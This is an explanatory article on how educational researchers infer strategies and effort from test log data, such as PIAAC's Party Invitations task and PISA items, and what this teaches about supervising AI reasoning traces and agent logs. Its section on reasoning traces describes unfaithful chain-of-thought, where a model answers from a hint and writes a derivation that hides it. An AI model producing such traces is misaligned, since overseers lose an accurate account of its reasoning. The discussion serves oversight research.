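# What educational measurement of problem-solving process data teaches about supervising AI reasoning

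## What is process data, and what corresponds to it in an AI model?

Process data are time-stamped records of what a person does while working on a task, as opposed to the final answer. Most come from tests taken on a computer, because the testing software can store every click, keystroke and opened page. Psychometricians, who design and study tests of ability, use these records to work out which strategy a test-taker followed, how much effort they made and where an attempt went wrong.

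People who build and supervise artificial intelligence (AI) now do something similar. Many AI models write a long stretch of reasoning before answering. Developers may score the steps of that reasoning during training, and they also read it for evidence of how the model reached its answer. Like psychometricians, they infer a process from the record it produced, but psychometricians have had longer to learn how such inferences fail.

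### The Party Invitations task

Many of the records that psychometricians analyse come from two international surveys run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries. The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-old students. The Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC), also known as the Survey of Adult Skills, tests people aged 16 to 65 on literacy, numeracy and the use of digital tools to solve practical problems. According to *Research data center for data on adult education*, a guide from the German social science institute GESIS, the 2012 PIAAC study was the first large international assessment to measure adults' skills entirely by computer, and its software logged most of what people did.

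*Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (Hwangbo, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a PIAAC task called Party Invitations, in which the test-taker plays the host of a party. The screen shows instructions on the left and a simulated email program on the right. The test-taker reads the replies to the invitation and sorts them into two folders, one for guests who can come and one for guests who cannot. The score runs from 0 to 3. About half of the 1,340 people in the United States sample got full marks, and the median time was 99 seconds.

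Hwangbo and colleagues print part of one American's log. Each row below is a log event, meaning one recorded entry with its time.

| Seconds since the task appeared | Event | Object |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Start | |
| 32.5 | Mail drag | Email 101 |
| 35.6 | Folder viewed | Can Come |
| 35.6 | Mail drop | Can Come |
| 35.6 | Mail moved | Email 101, to Can Come |
| 36.6 | Folder viewed | Can Come |
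| 42.0 | Mail drag | Email 202 |
| 51.8 | Folder viewed | Can Come |
| 51.9 | Mail drop | Can Come |
| 51.9 | Mail moved | Email 202, to Can Come |

The person moved email 101 in one action, which left four entries in the log. The first "folder viewed" entry comes 44 milliseconds before the drop, so it can hardly mean that the person stopped to look inside the folder. Hwangbo and colleagues removed that entry when they cleaned the data.

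The log also shows a mistake. Park, Hwangbo and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Representation-Learning Item Response Model for Identifying Behaviorally Important Actions* that email 101 is a reply the test-taker should sort, but emails 201 and 202 are irrelevant to the task. This person filed email 202 and then email 201 under Can Come, and picked up email 201 three more times in the next half minute. Across the American sample, Park and colleagues found that dragging either email was associated with wrong answers, even after controlling for each person's ability and the item's difficulty. The log doesn't record why this person made the mistake; they may have misread the emails or misunderstood which ones to sort. The first 32 seconds are just as ambiguous, since reading, planning and looking out of the window would all leave the same gap.

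### One wrong answer, several ways of working

People who scored zero on the Party Invitations task behaved in very different ways. Ulitzsch, He and Pohl (2022), in *Using Sequence Mining Techniques for Understanding Incorrect Behavioral Patterns on Interactive Tasks*, studied the 385 Americans who earned no credit on it. They compared every pair of logs by their shared actions, the order of those actions and the time spent on them, then grouped the most similar logs. This produced 95 groups, 28 of which contained only one person. Only 79 of the 385 people had moved any email.

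Eight people went on to the next task after about 9 seconds without doing anything else. Another fifteen also did nothing else, but waited about 97 seconds before moving on. A third group, of seven people, spent about 74 seconds on the task and moved the wrong emails. Ulitzsch and colleagues suggest that the first group was disengaged, which in psychometrics means not making an effort to solve the task. Nine seconds is hardly enough time to read it. They suggest that the second group found the task too difficult, and that the third could operate the program but could not pick out the right information.

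The average estimate of problem-solving proficiency was 224 in both the 9-second and the 97-second group, so a score report would show no difference between them. The logs of later tasks show that the quick group kept spending less time than other people who had failed Party Invitations, while the slow group spent about as long as those others. This pattern fits the proposed explanation but doesn't prove it, and Ulitzsch and colleagues call their interpretations speculative. A later paper, *Does sequence mining uncover generalizable behavioral patterns?* (Ulitzsch, Tetzlaff and colleagues, 2026), is more wary of the whole approach, cautioning that patterns found this way may be meaningless or may not hold beyond the task that produced them.

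People who succeed also differ in how they work. Provasnik's *Process data, the new frontier for assessment development* plots the typing of four American students in a trial of a national writing test. One wrote steadily and stopped once to delete and rewrite. Another typed nothing for almost half the time and then wrote without a break. All four received 6 points out of 6. Anyone who had used the steady writer's log as the standard for good writing would have misjudged the student who typed nothing at first.

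### Constructs and validity

No log contains the fact that someone "made no effort." Effort is an example of what psychometricians call a construct, the attribute that a measure is meant to capture. Other examples are planning and reading ability. Nobody observes a construct directly. Zumbo, Maddox and Care, in *Process and Product in Computer-Based Assessments*, use Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's 1955 definition of a construct as an attribute that researchers postulate in people and assume to show up in test performance.

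Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a stated interpretation and use of a measure. Validity is a property of the interpretation, so the same number can support one claim and fail to support another. Spending nine seconds on Party Invitations is good evidence that a person did not read every email. It is weaker evidence that the person was unmotivated, and very poor evidence that the person cannot sort email. Zumbo and colleagues distinguish validity from validation, the work of gathering the evidence and judging validity from it.

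One of the two classic threats to validity is construct-irrelevant variance, which means that people's results differ because of something other than the construct. If a teacher prints an arithmetic test in tiny type, pupils who left their glasses at home will lose marks, and the marks will partly measure eyesight. PIAAC has a similar problem. Hwangbo and colleagues note that older adults drag and drop less often than younger ones, so an item that rewards dragging can produce different scores for age groups that solve problems equally well.

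Construct underrepresentation means that a measure misses part of the construct it is meant to measure. For example, a driving test held only in an empty car park shows how people steer and park, but not how they behave in traffic. Party Invitations would have this fault if it were the only item in a test of digital problem solving. PIAAC's designers included goal-setting and planning in that construct, but according to Ulitzsch and colleagues, this item mainly covers finding and using information.

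Both threats apply to process data as much as to scores. Psychometricians usually turn log events into process indicators, which are variables meant to reflect some feature of how a person worked. The rules for computing these indicators need their own justification. If total time is the indicator and effort is the construct, slow readers will appear to try harder than fast ones, which is construct-irrelevant variance. The indicator will also miss differences in concentration between people who take the same amount of time.

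Researchers use the indicators to study the response process, the mental operations by which someone arrives at an answer. Zumbo and colleagues complain that researchers often use this term for the data themselves. They agree with an earlier group, led by Kadriye Ercikan, that described both logs and spoken reports as "traces of processes". Drawing a conclusion from these traces always involves choices. Provasnik compares log files to raw video of a classroom, where researchers have to decide what to code and which categories to use.

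### Reasoning traces and action logs

A language model is a program that produces text in small pieces, computing each one from the text so far. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write at length before it answers. This preliminary text is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. In the trace for a mathematics problem, the model might set up an equation, solve it, find a mistake and start again.

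Models can also operate other software by writing tool calls, which are short formatted commands such as a request to open a file. The software runs the command and returns the result, which becomes part of the text the model works from. An agent is a model that works on a task through a series of tool calls, and its action log is the record of those calls and their results.

If a developer gave Party Invitations to an agent, the action log would contain a command to open email 101, the text of that email, a command to move it to Can Come and a confirmation from the email program. Between the two commands, the reasoning trace might contain a sentence explaining that the email belongs in Can Come because the sender has accepted. The agent's record may therefore include written reasoning where the American's log has only a 32-second gap.

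The developer could score this work in two ways. In outcome supervision, the developer scores only the final answer, by checking which emails ended up in which folder. In process supervision, the developer scores the individual steps of the reasoning. Because traces are long and numerous, developers may use a process reward model, a second model trained to score each reasoning step of the first. Developers can use either kind of score to evaluate a finished model or to train one. In training, they use the scores to adjust the model so that it is more likely to produce the kind of work that scored well.

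The two methods give different scores when bad reasoning leads to a good result. For example, a model might decide in its trace that a guest is coming because the reply is long. If the guest is in fact coming, the email still lands in the right folder. Outcome supervision gives this full credit, while process supervision should mark the step down, provided that the human or automated scorer recognises the mistake.

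Faithfulness is how far a reasoning trace reflects what produced the model's answer, and it differs from correctness. A model might choose an answer because of a hint in the question's wording, then write a sound derivation that never mentions the hint. That trace would be correct but unfaithful. A trace can also be faithful but wrong, if it shows the mistake the model made in reaching its answer. Researchers try to tell these cases apart by experiment, for instance by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the trace mentions it.

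The computation inside a model's network is the closest equivalent to the response process in a test-taker's head. Researchers can inspect that computation and run the same model on the same question a thousand times, neither of which a psychometrician can do with a test-taker. But the numbers inside the network are unlabeled, so researchers still have to interpret them to learn why the model gave an answer.

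### Three human records and two AI records

Actions logged during a test are largely a by-product. The OECD presents the recording in PIAAC as a consequence of delivering the test by computer, and Provasnik points out that nobody moved tests onto computers to study thinking. Test takers are trying to finish the task, and the computer records their actions without any effort on their part. *Process Data*, by Zhang, He and Kwon, uses a 2012 PISA task as a teaching example. Students adjust three controls and watch the temperature and humidity change. The score comes from a separate question at the end, while the log contains every setting they tried.

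In a think-aloud study, a researcher asks participants to say what is going through their minds as they work and records the speech. Test designers have traditionally done this in trials, to learn whether a question calls for the thinking they intended. Zumbo and colleagues stress that the purpose was to help interpret scores, not to produce them. Participants therefore know someone is listening, but they usually have no marks at stake. Researchers have long disagreed about how far to trust what participants say.

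Written working is the set of calculations that a pupil hands in to a marker with the answer. Pupils write some of it for their own use, because few people can do long division in their heads. They write some of it for the marker, who may give credit for a correct method even when the answer is wrong. A pupil who knows this has a reason to tidy the page, and sometimes to add steps after finding the answer another way.

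| Record | Who or what produces it | Does it help in reaching the answer? | Does anyone score it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged actions | Testing software | No, the test-taker never sees it | Usually not |
| Thinking aloud | Test-taker, at a researcher's request | Not intended to | Usually not |
| Written working | Test-taker | Often | Often |
| Action log of an AI agent | Software, from the model's commands | Yes, the model works from earlier results | Sometimes |
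| Reasoning trace | The model | It can, since the model computes its answer from text that includes the trace | Under process supervision |

An agent's action log is closest to a clickstream, the sequence of clicks and page views in a human log. Both record actions in software in order, without the reasons for them. But an agent normally works from its own earlier calls and their results, whereas people taking PIAAC don't consult their logs. A pause in a person's log may also reflect thought or distraction, while the delay between two tool calls depends largely on how much text the model generated and how fast the hardware ran.

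The reasoning trace is harder to match to one kind of process data. It reads like someone thinking aloud, in ordinary language with false starts and second thoughts. But a person who thinks aloud could usually have solved the problem silently, whereas a model may need to write out a long calculation because each new piece of text depends on the pieces before it. In that respect the trace is more like a pupil's written working. Even so, it may not account for the answer, because the network performs computations that never appear in the trace, just as a pupil has thoughts that never reach the paper.

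A reasoning trace is more like a student's written working when the developer scores its steps, because both are then marked. If the developer scores only the answer, the steps earn no marks, but training still favours whatever kind of trace tends to come before a correct answer. Two traces can therefore read alike but come from models trained differently, and a reader who sees only the text cannot tell which kind of human record is the better comparison.

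## How is a problem-solving strategy identified from a log of actions?

Different ways of thinking can leave the same record, such as the 32-second gap in the Party Invitations log. Test designers can reduce this ambiguity, but not remove it, by deciding before the test which actions will count as evidence of which strategy. The usual method is evidence-centered design, which the psychometrician Robert Mislevy and others set out in 2003.

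### From a click to a claim

Evidence-centered design has three main parts. In the student model, designers state the construct they want to make a claim about. In the evidence model, they decide what behaviour would be evidence of it and how to score that behaviour. In the task model, they describe a task that gives people a reason to show the behaviour. For example, a driving examiner who wants to know whether learners check their mirrors before changing lanes needs a route with a lane change. An examiner who picks the route first may end the test with no evidence about mirror checks.

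Goldhammer, Hahnel and colleagues apply this scheme to log data in *From byproduct to design factor*, using a PIAAC item called Job Search. The test-taker sees a simulated search engine with links to job sites and has to bookmark every site that requires neither registration nor a fee. Two sites qualify. The construct is the allocation of cognitive resources, which here means giving time to the information the task requires. The proposed evidence is time spent on relevant pages.

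The item suits this plan because people have to open a site to check its conditions, and the log records this. If they had to choose from the titles and excerpts on the results page alone, the log would not show which excerpts they had read.

One log records a click on a text link at 164,959 milliseconds and a click on the browser's home button at 166,984. The first entry identifies the link's destination only as page 14 of unit 10, so an analyst has to know the item to recognise it as Great Jobs, one of the two correct sites. The table shows the steps from these two clicks to a claim about the person.

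| Step | In the Job Search item | What the analyst has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Log events | Link clicked at 164,959; home button clicked at 166,984 | The software stored every relevant click |
| Actions | The person opened Great Jobs, then went back to the results | The codes in the log match these pages |
| State | A visit to a relevant page lasting 2,025 milliseconds | The page stayed open between the two clicks |
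| Process indicator | Total time on all relevant pages | The analyst chose the right pages |
| Claim | How much attention the person gave to the information needed | The person was reading while the page was open |

In this scheme, an action happens at one moment, while a state lasts for some time. Goldhammer and colleagues separate both from raw log events because programmers often design those events for debugging, and testing systems store them in different formats. The same click can also represent different actions depending on the context. For example, clicking the home button might mean that someone has finished checking a site, or that they opened it by mistake.

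The assumptions get harder to defend further down the table. Two seconds is probably too short to find out whether a site charges a fee, so this visit adds little evidence of careful reading. The person may also have been thinking about something else while the page was open. Goldhammer and colleagues cite this as an example of construct-irrelevant variance, and researchers need separate studies to measure its effect.

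Researchers often can't follow the order that evidence-centered design recommends, because they start with logs from a test that someone else built to score answers. They then look for constructs that the logs might reflect. Goldhammer and colleagues warn that such logs may lack the events needed to identify the behaviour of interest.

### Varying one thing at a time

One of the most studied strategies in these logs is varying one thing at a time, which psychologists also call the control-of-variables strategy. It is the basic logic of a scientific experiment. Suppose someone turns up two controls on an unfamiliar heater and the room gets warmer. Either control could be responsible, or both. If the person had moved only one control, they would have learned what that control does.

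A computer can check a log for this strategy with a simple rule. The test-taker gets credit for changing each input at least once while holding all the others constant, and otherwise gets none. The example below is from a task called Handball Training, in which students play a handball coach and try to work out how three kinds of training affect the players. Each row records one press of the "Apply" button.

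| Time | Training A | Training B | Training C | Motivation | Throwing power | Exhaustion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15:13:21 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 17 | 15 | 15 |
| 15:13:23 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 17 | 17 | 15 |
| 15:13:26 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 19 | 17 |

This log meets the rule because the student tried each kind of training alone. In the last row, only Training A is on, and throwing power and exhaustion have each risen by two points. Unless those values change on their own, Training A affects both. But the rule doesn't require the student to notice this, so someone who pressed the three buttons in turn just to be orderly would get the same credit.

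The rule would also work on an AI agent's action log, since it refers only to settings. If the agent's reasoning trace contained a plan to change one control at a time, the log would show whether the agent did so.

The strategy became prominent through Climate Control, a 2012 PISA task about temperature and humidity. In 2015 Greiff, Wüstenberg and Avvisati analysed the logs of 16,219 students from 44 countries and economies. Students who varied one control at a time did much better on the PISA problem-solving test as a whole, and countries where more students used the strategy tended to have higher average scores. This is good evidence that the rule detects something related to problem solving, but it doesn't establish that the strategy caused the higher scores. Students who are good at problem solving for other reasons may also be more likely to know the strategy.

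The rule for identifying a strategy can differ between tasks. *The Uses of Process Data in PISA* (OECD, 2023) describes a prototype item for Learning in the Digital World, a test in PISA 2025. Students run simulated experiments to find out how ticket price and distance to the cinema affect people's ratings of a film. In one log, a student sets the distance to 1 and, less than two seconds later, the ticket price to 2. To get credit for the strategy, a student must run three experiments with different ticket prices and the same distance. The Handball Training rule required only one isolated change for each input.

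The stricter rule makes sense when a relationship may be curved. In another prototype item, about growing tomatoes, the yield rises as light goes from low to normal and falls when it becomes too strong. A student who compared only low and normal light would have run a controlled experiment and still concluded that more light is always better. Researchers who report the share of students who "used the strategy" therefore need to state which rule they applied.

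The film item's drop-down menus can cause the same problem as dragging and dropping in PIAAC, because students who can't use the menus won't satisfy the rule even if they understand controlled experiments. The OECD recommends running pilot studies to find such problems, then changing the indicator or the task.

*Evaluating Students’ Scientific Inquiry Strategies in Large-Scale Digital Assessments* (Srivastava, Linsenmayer and colleagues, 2025) replaced the yes-or-no rule with a scale. It scored 6,800 students on the tomato item in a pilot study across 63 countries, giving up to three points for the number of different experiments they ran and up to three for how well they controlled the variables. The average was 2.04 out of 6.

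Students got a separate score, out of 8, for working out the relationships from their results, which included choosing the right graph and the experiments that supported it. The average was 1.57, and half of the students scored zero. This score had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the experiment score, where 1 would mean that both scores put the students in the same order. Students who experimented well usually drew better conclusions, but many ran at least some useful experiments and learned little from them. The experiment score also depends partly on quantity, since three different experiments earn a point even if the student chose them at random.

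### Students who used the strategy and failed

A study of 1,399 Finnish ninth-graders looked more closely at the gap between running good experiments and solving the problem. To solve the Handball Training problem, the students had to draw lines in a diagram connecting each kind of training to the qualities it affected. The researchers used the rule described above to identify which students had varied one thing at a time.

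Of the 666 students who used the strategy, 523 (78.5%) solved the task. Of the 733 who did not, 21 (2.9%) did. The strategy was therefore close to necessary for success, but 143 students used it and still failed.

The researchers found no significant difference in time on the task or number of actions between these 143 students and the others who used the strategy. An analyst could not have told the two groups apart from those totals alone, so the researchers looked at the order of the actions.

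They reduced each student's work to a string of the letters S and M. S stood for a trial in the simulated scenario (one press of "Apply"), and M stood for a change to the model (one line drawn or removed in the diagram). They then cut the strings into n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive items. Researchers first used n-grams to classify text, where the items may be letters or words.

One hypothetical student tests all three kinds of training (S) and then draws three lines (M), which gives SSSMMM. Another draws a line after each test, which gives SMSMSM. Both use the strategy and take six actions, so their totals are the same, but their pairs of adjacent actions differ because they worked in a different order. The first string contains the pairs SS, SS, SM, MM and MM, while the second contains SM, MS, SM, MS and SM.

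The researchers counted every sequence of two, three and four consecutive actions and gave more weight to rare sequences. For each sequence they calculated a chi-square value, which measures how far the counts depart from what one would expect if students who succeeded and students who failed produced it equally often. The largest values were 76.3 for SSSS (four trials in a row) and 67.1 for MMMM (four changes to the diagram in a row). Students who failed were more likely to produce SSSS, and students who succeeded were more likely to produce MMMM.

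To explain this, the researchers suggest that the unsuccessful students did not write down what they learned after each trial, so they had to remember several results while running more tests, which made the task harder. If so, students need to manage the information they gain as well as know how to run an experiment. The researchers formed this explanation after seeing the results and say that experiments should test it.

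The study's own data give reason to doubt that drawing a line after each trial was the key to success. If it were, the successful students should have alternated between S and M more often, but the runs SM, MS and SMSM occurred about equally often in the two groups. The result for MMMM may simply reflect complete answers, because students answered the task by drawing lines. Long runs of trials could be a symptom of confusion, as a student who can't make sense of the results may keep testing.

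The run SSSS also appeared in the strings of only 25 of the 666 students, according to the published counts, so it can't account for most of the 143 failures.

The counts are also inconsistent with the rule. Each of the 666 students must have run at least three trials to meet it, so their strings should contain at least 1,998 S's. But in the table of pairs, an S is followed by another letter only 553 times, and at most 666 S's can end a string, so the total can be no more than 1,219. Some trials may be missing from the strings, or the coding may have differed from its description. The comparison of success rates doesn't depend on these strings and is much stronger evidence.

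To test the memory explanation, researchers could require a randomly chosen half of the students to update the diagram after every trial, then compare how many in each half solved the task.

### Rules and patterns

The Finnish researchers began with a rule taken from theory, then searched the data for patterns that the rule had missed. Goldhammer and colleagues call the second approach data-driven and divide it into supervised and unsupervised searches. In a supervised search, a computer looks for features of the log that predict a known result, such as success on the task, as in the n-gram comparison. In an unsupervised search, the computer groups similar logs without a result to predict, as in the study of people who scored zero on Party Invitations.

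A rule is easier to check than a pattern found by searching the logs, because anyone can read the rule, apply it to a log and object that it's too strict or too lenient. But researchers who use only rules will find only the strategies they thought of. A search can find unexpected behaviour, though the researcher has to name the pattern after seeing it, and it's usually easy to find a plausible name.

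Researchers can also use theory to decide what the computer will compare. *Exploring Behavioural Patterns during Complex Problem-Solving* (2020) used the logs of 30,098 students on two PISA 2012 tasks. The researchers first coded every interaction as exploration, goal-directed behaviour or a reset, and noted whether the exploration or goal-directed behaviour was new or repeated. They then used a computer to group students whose whole sequences were similar. The groups were easier to interpret than groups based on raw clicks would have been, because each step already had a meaning.

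A study of French ninth-graders shows what can still go wrong. In an item called Product Equation, students enter a number into a simulated calculator. The calculator multiplies the number by 3 and adds 2, separately subtracts 3 from the original number, and then multiplies the two results. Students have to find a number that makes the final result zero, either by trying numbers until one works or by using algebra. If they enter the letter x, the calculator displays (3x + 2)(x − 3). A product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so the answers are 3 and −2/3. Either one earned full credit.

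For this item, de Schipper, Feskens and colleagues defined eleven variables in *Identifying students' solution strategies in digital mathematics assessment using log data* (2025) and wrote down in advance how most of them should differ between the two strategies. They expected students who used algebra to enter x more often, spend longer away from the screen and find −2/3 more often. A statistical model then used seven of the variables to sort 802 students into groups, and the researchers named the groups.

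| Group | Students | Median longest pause (seconds) | Median number of interactions | Entered x | Answered −2/3 | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 178 | 53.5 | 5 | 1.1% | 2.2% | 62.9% |
| Algebraic | 101 | 120.7 | 21 | 17.8% | 13.9% | 86.1% |
| Pragmatic | 228 | 22.3 | 13 | 3.1% | 1.3% | 91.2% |
| Trial and error | 177 | 33.7 | 26 | 26.0% | 5.6% | 94.9% |
| Disengaged | 118 | 19.2 | 3 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 24.6% |

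The researchers expected entering x to be the clearest sign of algebra, but it was more common in the trial-and-error group. In a doctoral thesis that includes the study, de Schipper (2026) suggests that the on-screen button for x prompted students to press it to see what happened. Some students who used algebra may also not have known that the calculator could display the expression. The researchers could see that their expectation had failed only because they had written it down beforehand.

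The evidence for the label "algebraic" is therefore mostly long pauses. These students typically had one gap of about two minutes, which fits with working on paper but also with being stuck. Only about one in seven gave the answer −2/3, although the algebra gives both 3 and −2/3. This is only weak evidence against the label, because the question asked "which number" in the singular and many students may have stopped at 3. The researchers also expected the algebraic group to have higher mathematical ability than the trial-and-error group, but found no significant difference.

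The number of groups was also partly a matter of judgment. The fit statistics slightly favoured six groups over five, but two of the six behaved so similarly that the researchers kept five. This is a reasonable way to choose categories that teachers can use. It also means another team could divide the same students differently without making a mistake.

Strategies identified in one task may not carry over to another. One variable in the French study was whether a student entered −2/3, which would mean nothing in a different equation. A computer can search any log for n-grams, but those it finds may be just as specific to the task, and longer ones tend to be more so. Stadler (2023), in *20 years of interactive tasks in large‐scale assessments*, concludes that most findings from process data remain tied to particular tasks. Varying one thing at a time is easier than most strategies to apply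 across tasks because researchers can define it without referring to what a task's variables represent.

The French study also left out the order in which students tried their numbers. One student might enter 10, 6, 4 and 3, getting closer to the answer, 3, each time, while another enters 4, 10, 6 and 3. Both tried four different values and found the answer, so their counts would be identical. But the first student seems to have used each result to choose the next number, while the second may have been guessing.

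## How do statistical models infer hidden states from sequences of actions?

Other statistical methods keep the order of actions, which the French study left out. In some of them, researchers also assume that a hidden state, such as a stage of work or a belief about the task, produced the actions, and they estimate that state from the log.

### Hidden Markov models

In a hidden Markov model, a person is always in one of a few states that nobody can observe. After each action, the person may stay in the same state or switch to another. Initial probabilities give the chance of starting in each state, transition probabilities give the chance of each switch, and emission probabilities give the chance of each action in each state.

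For a sequence of actions *a* and states *S*, the model multiplies these probabilities together, where the vertical bar means "given":

P(a, S) = P(S₁) P(a₁ | S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) P(a₂ | S₂) × P(S₃ | S₂) P(a₃ | S₃) × …

The formula makes the simplifying assumptions that a person's next state depends only on their present state, and that each action depends only on the state they are in at that moment.

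Suppose that people doing the Party Invitations task are either exploring (finding out what the emails say) or executing (filing them), and that the log contains only two actions, viewing an email and moving one. The numbers below are invented.

| | If exploring | If executing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting in this state | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chance of a view | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Chance of a move | 0.2 | 0.7 |
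| Chance of exploring next | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Chance of executing next | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The first action is a view. The chance of exploring and viewing is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the chance of executing and viewing is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Given the view, the probability of exploring is therefore 0.64 / 0.70, or about 91%.

The person may have switched states before the second action, so the chance of exploring is now 0.91 × 0.7 + 0.09 × 0.2, or about 0.66. The second action is a move, which is more typical of executing, so the same calculation as before lowers the chance of exploring to 0.35. The table shows these steps for two more actions.

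| Action | Chance of exploring before seeing the action | Chance after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| View | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Move | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Move | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| View | 0.27 | 0.50 |

After the fourth action, the last view, the chance that the person is exploring is 0.50. They may have gone back to reading, or they may be checking an email before filing it. A later action can help distinguish the two. If the fifth action is a move, the chance that the person was exploring at the fourth falls to 0.37.

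In real studies, researchers choose the number of states and a computer estimates the probabilities from many people's logs. It starts with a guess, works out how likely each state is at each action, adjusts the probabilities to match, and repeats these steps until the probabilities stop changing.

### Who names the states

The computer returns numbered states without names. The numbers are arbitrary, because swapping state 1 and state 2 throughout the model would not change how well it fits. Researchers name the states afterwards, based on which actions are most likely in each. Hwangbo and colleagues give the example of a state with mostly sorting and searching, which a researcher might call "use of tools". In the worked example above, the order was reversed, and the probabilities were chosen to match names that were already set.

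A model can fit the logs well even if its states do not correspond to mental states. Hwangbo and colleagues fitted models with one to nine states to the American logs of Party Invitations and compared them using AIC and BIC, two standard measures that reward fit and penalise complexity. These measures usually stop improving at some number of states, and researchers can choose that number. Here they improved with every state added, so the researchers reported nine states, the most they had tried. They note that a smaller number may be easier to interpret.

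Sorting a few emails probably doesn't take nine states of mind. Some of the extra states may reflect how the software works. For example, a drop usually follows a drag because that is how people move things with a mouse. A model can predict this by using one state for dragging and another for dropping, but the two states describe a single hand movement.

The model also can't use differences that the data leave out. To keep the list of actions short, the researchers treated viewing any email as the same action, so reading a reply was recorded the same way as reading an irrelevant message. This basic kind of model also ignores time, so it would not distinguish the people who did nothing on Party Invitations for 9 seconds from those who did nothing for 97.

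Comparing several tasks is also difficult because people in the same state may act differently on different tasks. *A Latent Markov Model for Noninvariant Measurements* (Kang, 2025) addresses this with a closely related model that lets the link between states and observations vary between items. Researchers who fit state models to AI reasoning traces also have to name the states themselves, so they face the same problem.

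### Measuring the distance between two logs

Multidimensional scaling starts from a simpler question, how different two logs are, and needs no hidden states. The measure that Hwangbo and colleagues use for two logs of lengths *T* and *T′* is

d = (f + g) / (T + T′)

Here *g* is the number of actions whose type appears in only one log. For actions found in both logs, *f* is the sum of the differences in their positions, divided by the length of the longer log.

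Suppose one log is view, drag, drop and another is drag, drop, view. Both contain the same actions, so *g* is zero. The view is two places apart, and the drag and the drop are each one place apart, so *f* is 4/3 and *d* is 0.22. A third log is view, quit. Its only action in common with the first log is the view, which is in the same position in both, so *f* is zero. The other three actions each appear in only one of the two logs, so *g* is 3 and *d* is 0.60. By this measure, the first log is closer to the log with the same actions in a different order than to the log that ends in quitting.

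After measuring the distance between every pair of logs, a computer gives each person a point in space so that the distances between points match the distances between logs as closely as possible. This is like redrawing a map from a table of distances between towns, where north may end up pointing in any direction. The coordinates of the logs also have no set meaning, so researchers look for other variables that correlate with them.

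Hwangbo and colleagues were able to use the coordinates for the American sample to reconstruct the behavioural variables they had observed directly. The coordinates are therefore a good summary of what people did, which is useful for prediction. However, researchers can't tell from this result which mental attributes, if any, the coordinates reflect.

The coordinates can also help find unfair items. An item shows differential item functioning when people from different groups have the same ability but different chances of answering it correctly. The gap between older and younger adults on tasks that reward dragging may be an example. Researchers can add the coordinates to the model that predicts correct answers and see whether the gap shrinks. In the tutorial, this helped identify and reduce group differences unrelated to the construct. But the chosen coordinates must reflect only irrelevant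 habits. If one of them also reflects skill at finding information, the adjustment will remove part of what the test is supposed to measure.

In a separate analysis, the same researchers grouped people by their n-grams. The groups were informative mainly among people who had answered incorrectly. This makes sense for Party Invitations, since there are few ways to file every email correctly but many ways to fail. The finding may not hold for tasks that people can solve in several ways, such as Product Equation. The tutorial takes all its examples from one item in one country and presents the numbers as illustrations.

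### Dividing a log into subtasks

People often work in short routines, such as opening an email, dragging it and dropping it. The subtask identification procedure looks for the boundaries between these routines. First, a neural network learns to predict each action from the ones before it. Then a computer measures how uncertain each prediction is, using a quantity called entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

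The sum runs over all possible next actions, and *p* is the predicted probability of each. If, after a drag, the network assigns 98% to a drop and 2% to one alternative, the entropy is about 0.10 (using natural logarithms). If four actions are equally likely after the drop, it is about 1.39. Entropy therefore tends to be low within a routine and to rise when the person could start any of several new ones. The procedure cuts the log at these peaks and groups the pieces that contain similar proportions of each action. The researcher then names the groups.

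Entropy can be high even when the person didn't hesitate. The network learned from everyone's logs, so entropy will be high wherever people tend to do different things next, even if each of them has a clear plan.

The researcher also has to decide how high a peak must be to count as a boundary. A low threshold splits the log into many small subtasks, and a high one may leave it whole. Hwangbo and colleagues, who demonstrate the procedure on the American sample, say there is no principled way to choose this threshold. They also find the results hard to evaluate without a set of correct boundaries for comparison.

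### Using process data to estimate ability

Most large tests estimate ability with item response theory, a family of models that relate a person's ability to their chance of answering each item correctly. These models normally use only the scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate Assessment via Process Data*, add information from the logs, in the form of coordinates from multidimensional scaling. Their method has two regressions for each item *j* and then an average over all *n* items:

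Tⱼ = E[θ̂ⱼ | X₋ⱼ]

Uⱼ = E[θ̂ | Tⱼ, Yⱼ]

θ̃ = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n

E[A | B] is the average value of A among people with a given value of B. Yⱼ is the score on item *j*, θ̂ⱼ is the ability estimate from that score alone, and θ̂ is the estimate from all the scores. X₋ⱼ is the process data from every item except *j*, and θ̃ is the new estimate.

If item *j* is Party Invitations, the first regression uses behaviour on the other tasks to predict success at sorting invitations. A habit such as double-clicking gets little weight unless it predicts success on a different task. The second regression combines the first regression's prediction with the person's actual score on Party Invitations to predict their whole-test ability estimate.

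Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the new estimate's average squared error at every level of ability is no larger than the old one's. Scores depend partly on luck, such as a careless slip, and averaging over people whose behaviour was equally informative removes some of its effect.

The method was tested on 2,304 people from five countries who had attempted all 14 PIAAC problem-solving items. Ability was estimated from up to seven items and compared with scores on the other seven, across 50 random splits. With process data, two items gave about the same error as five items scored in the usual way. Four items did at least as well as all seven without process data. This is a large gain, though the comparison scores were noisy because they came from only seven items.

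The researchers also read the logs of people whose two estimates differed most. Some had given correct answers but received a lower estimate once the process data were included. For example, they had checked every row of a long spreadsheet by eye instead of sorting it, or had typed out a list of recipients instead of pressing "Reply to all". Others had failed but received a higher estimate. Several had written the right email but never pressed "Send", and four of the ten in this group had sorted emails in the wrong folder.

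Giving credit for an unsent email seems reasonable, since the person had done most of the task. Lowering the estimate for someone who found the right answer slowly is harder to justify. Zhang and colleagues defend it by noting that people who used efficient strategies also scored better on other tasks, but they concede that test-takers may not know their methods count.

The mathematical result also requires that, among people of equal ability, the score on one item be unrelated to behaviour on the others. Lack of effort could break this assumption. A person who clicks through several tasks without trying will behave unusually on all of them and fail them for the same reason, so the method could score low effort as low ability. The study excluded anyone who had skipped an item, so it provides little evidence about such people.

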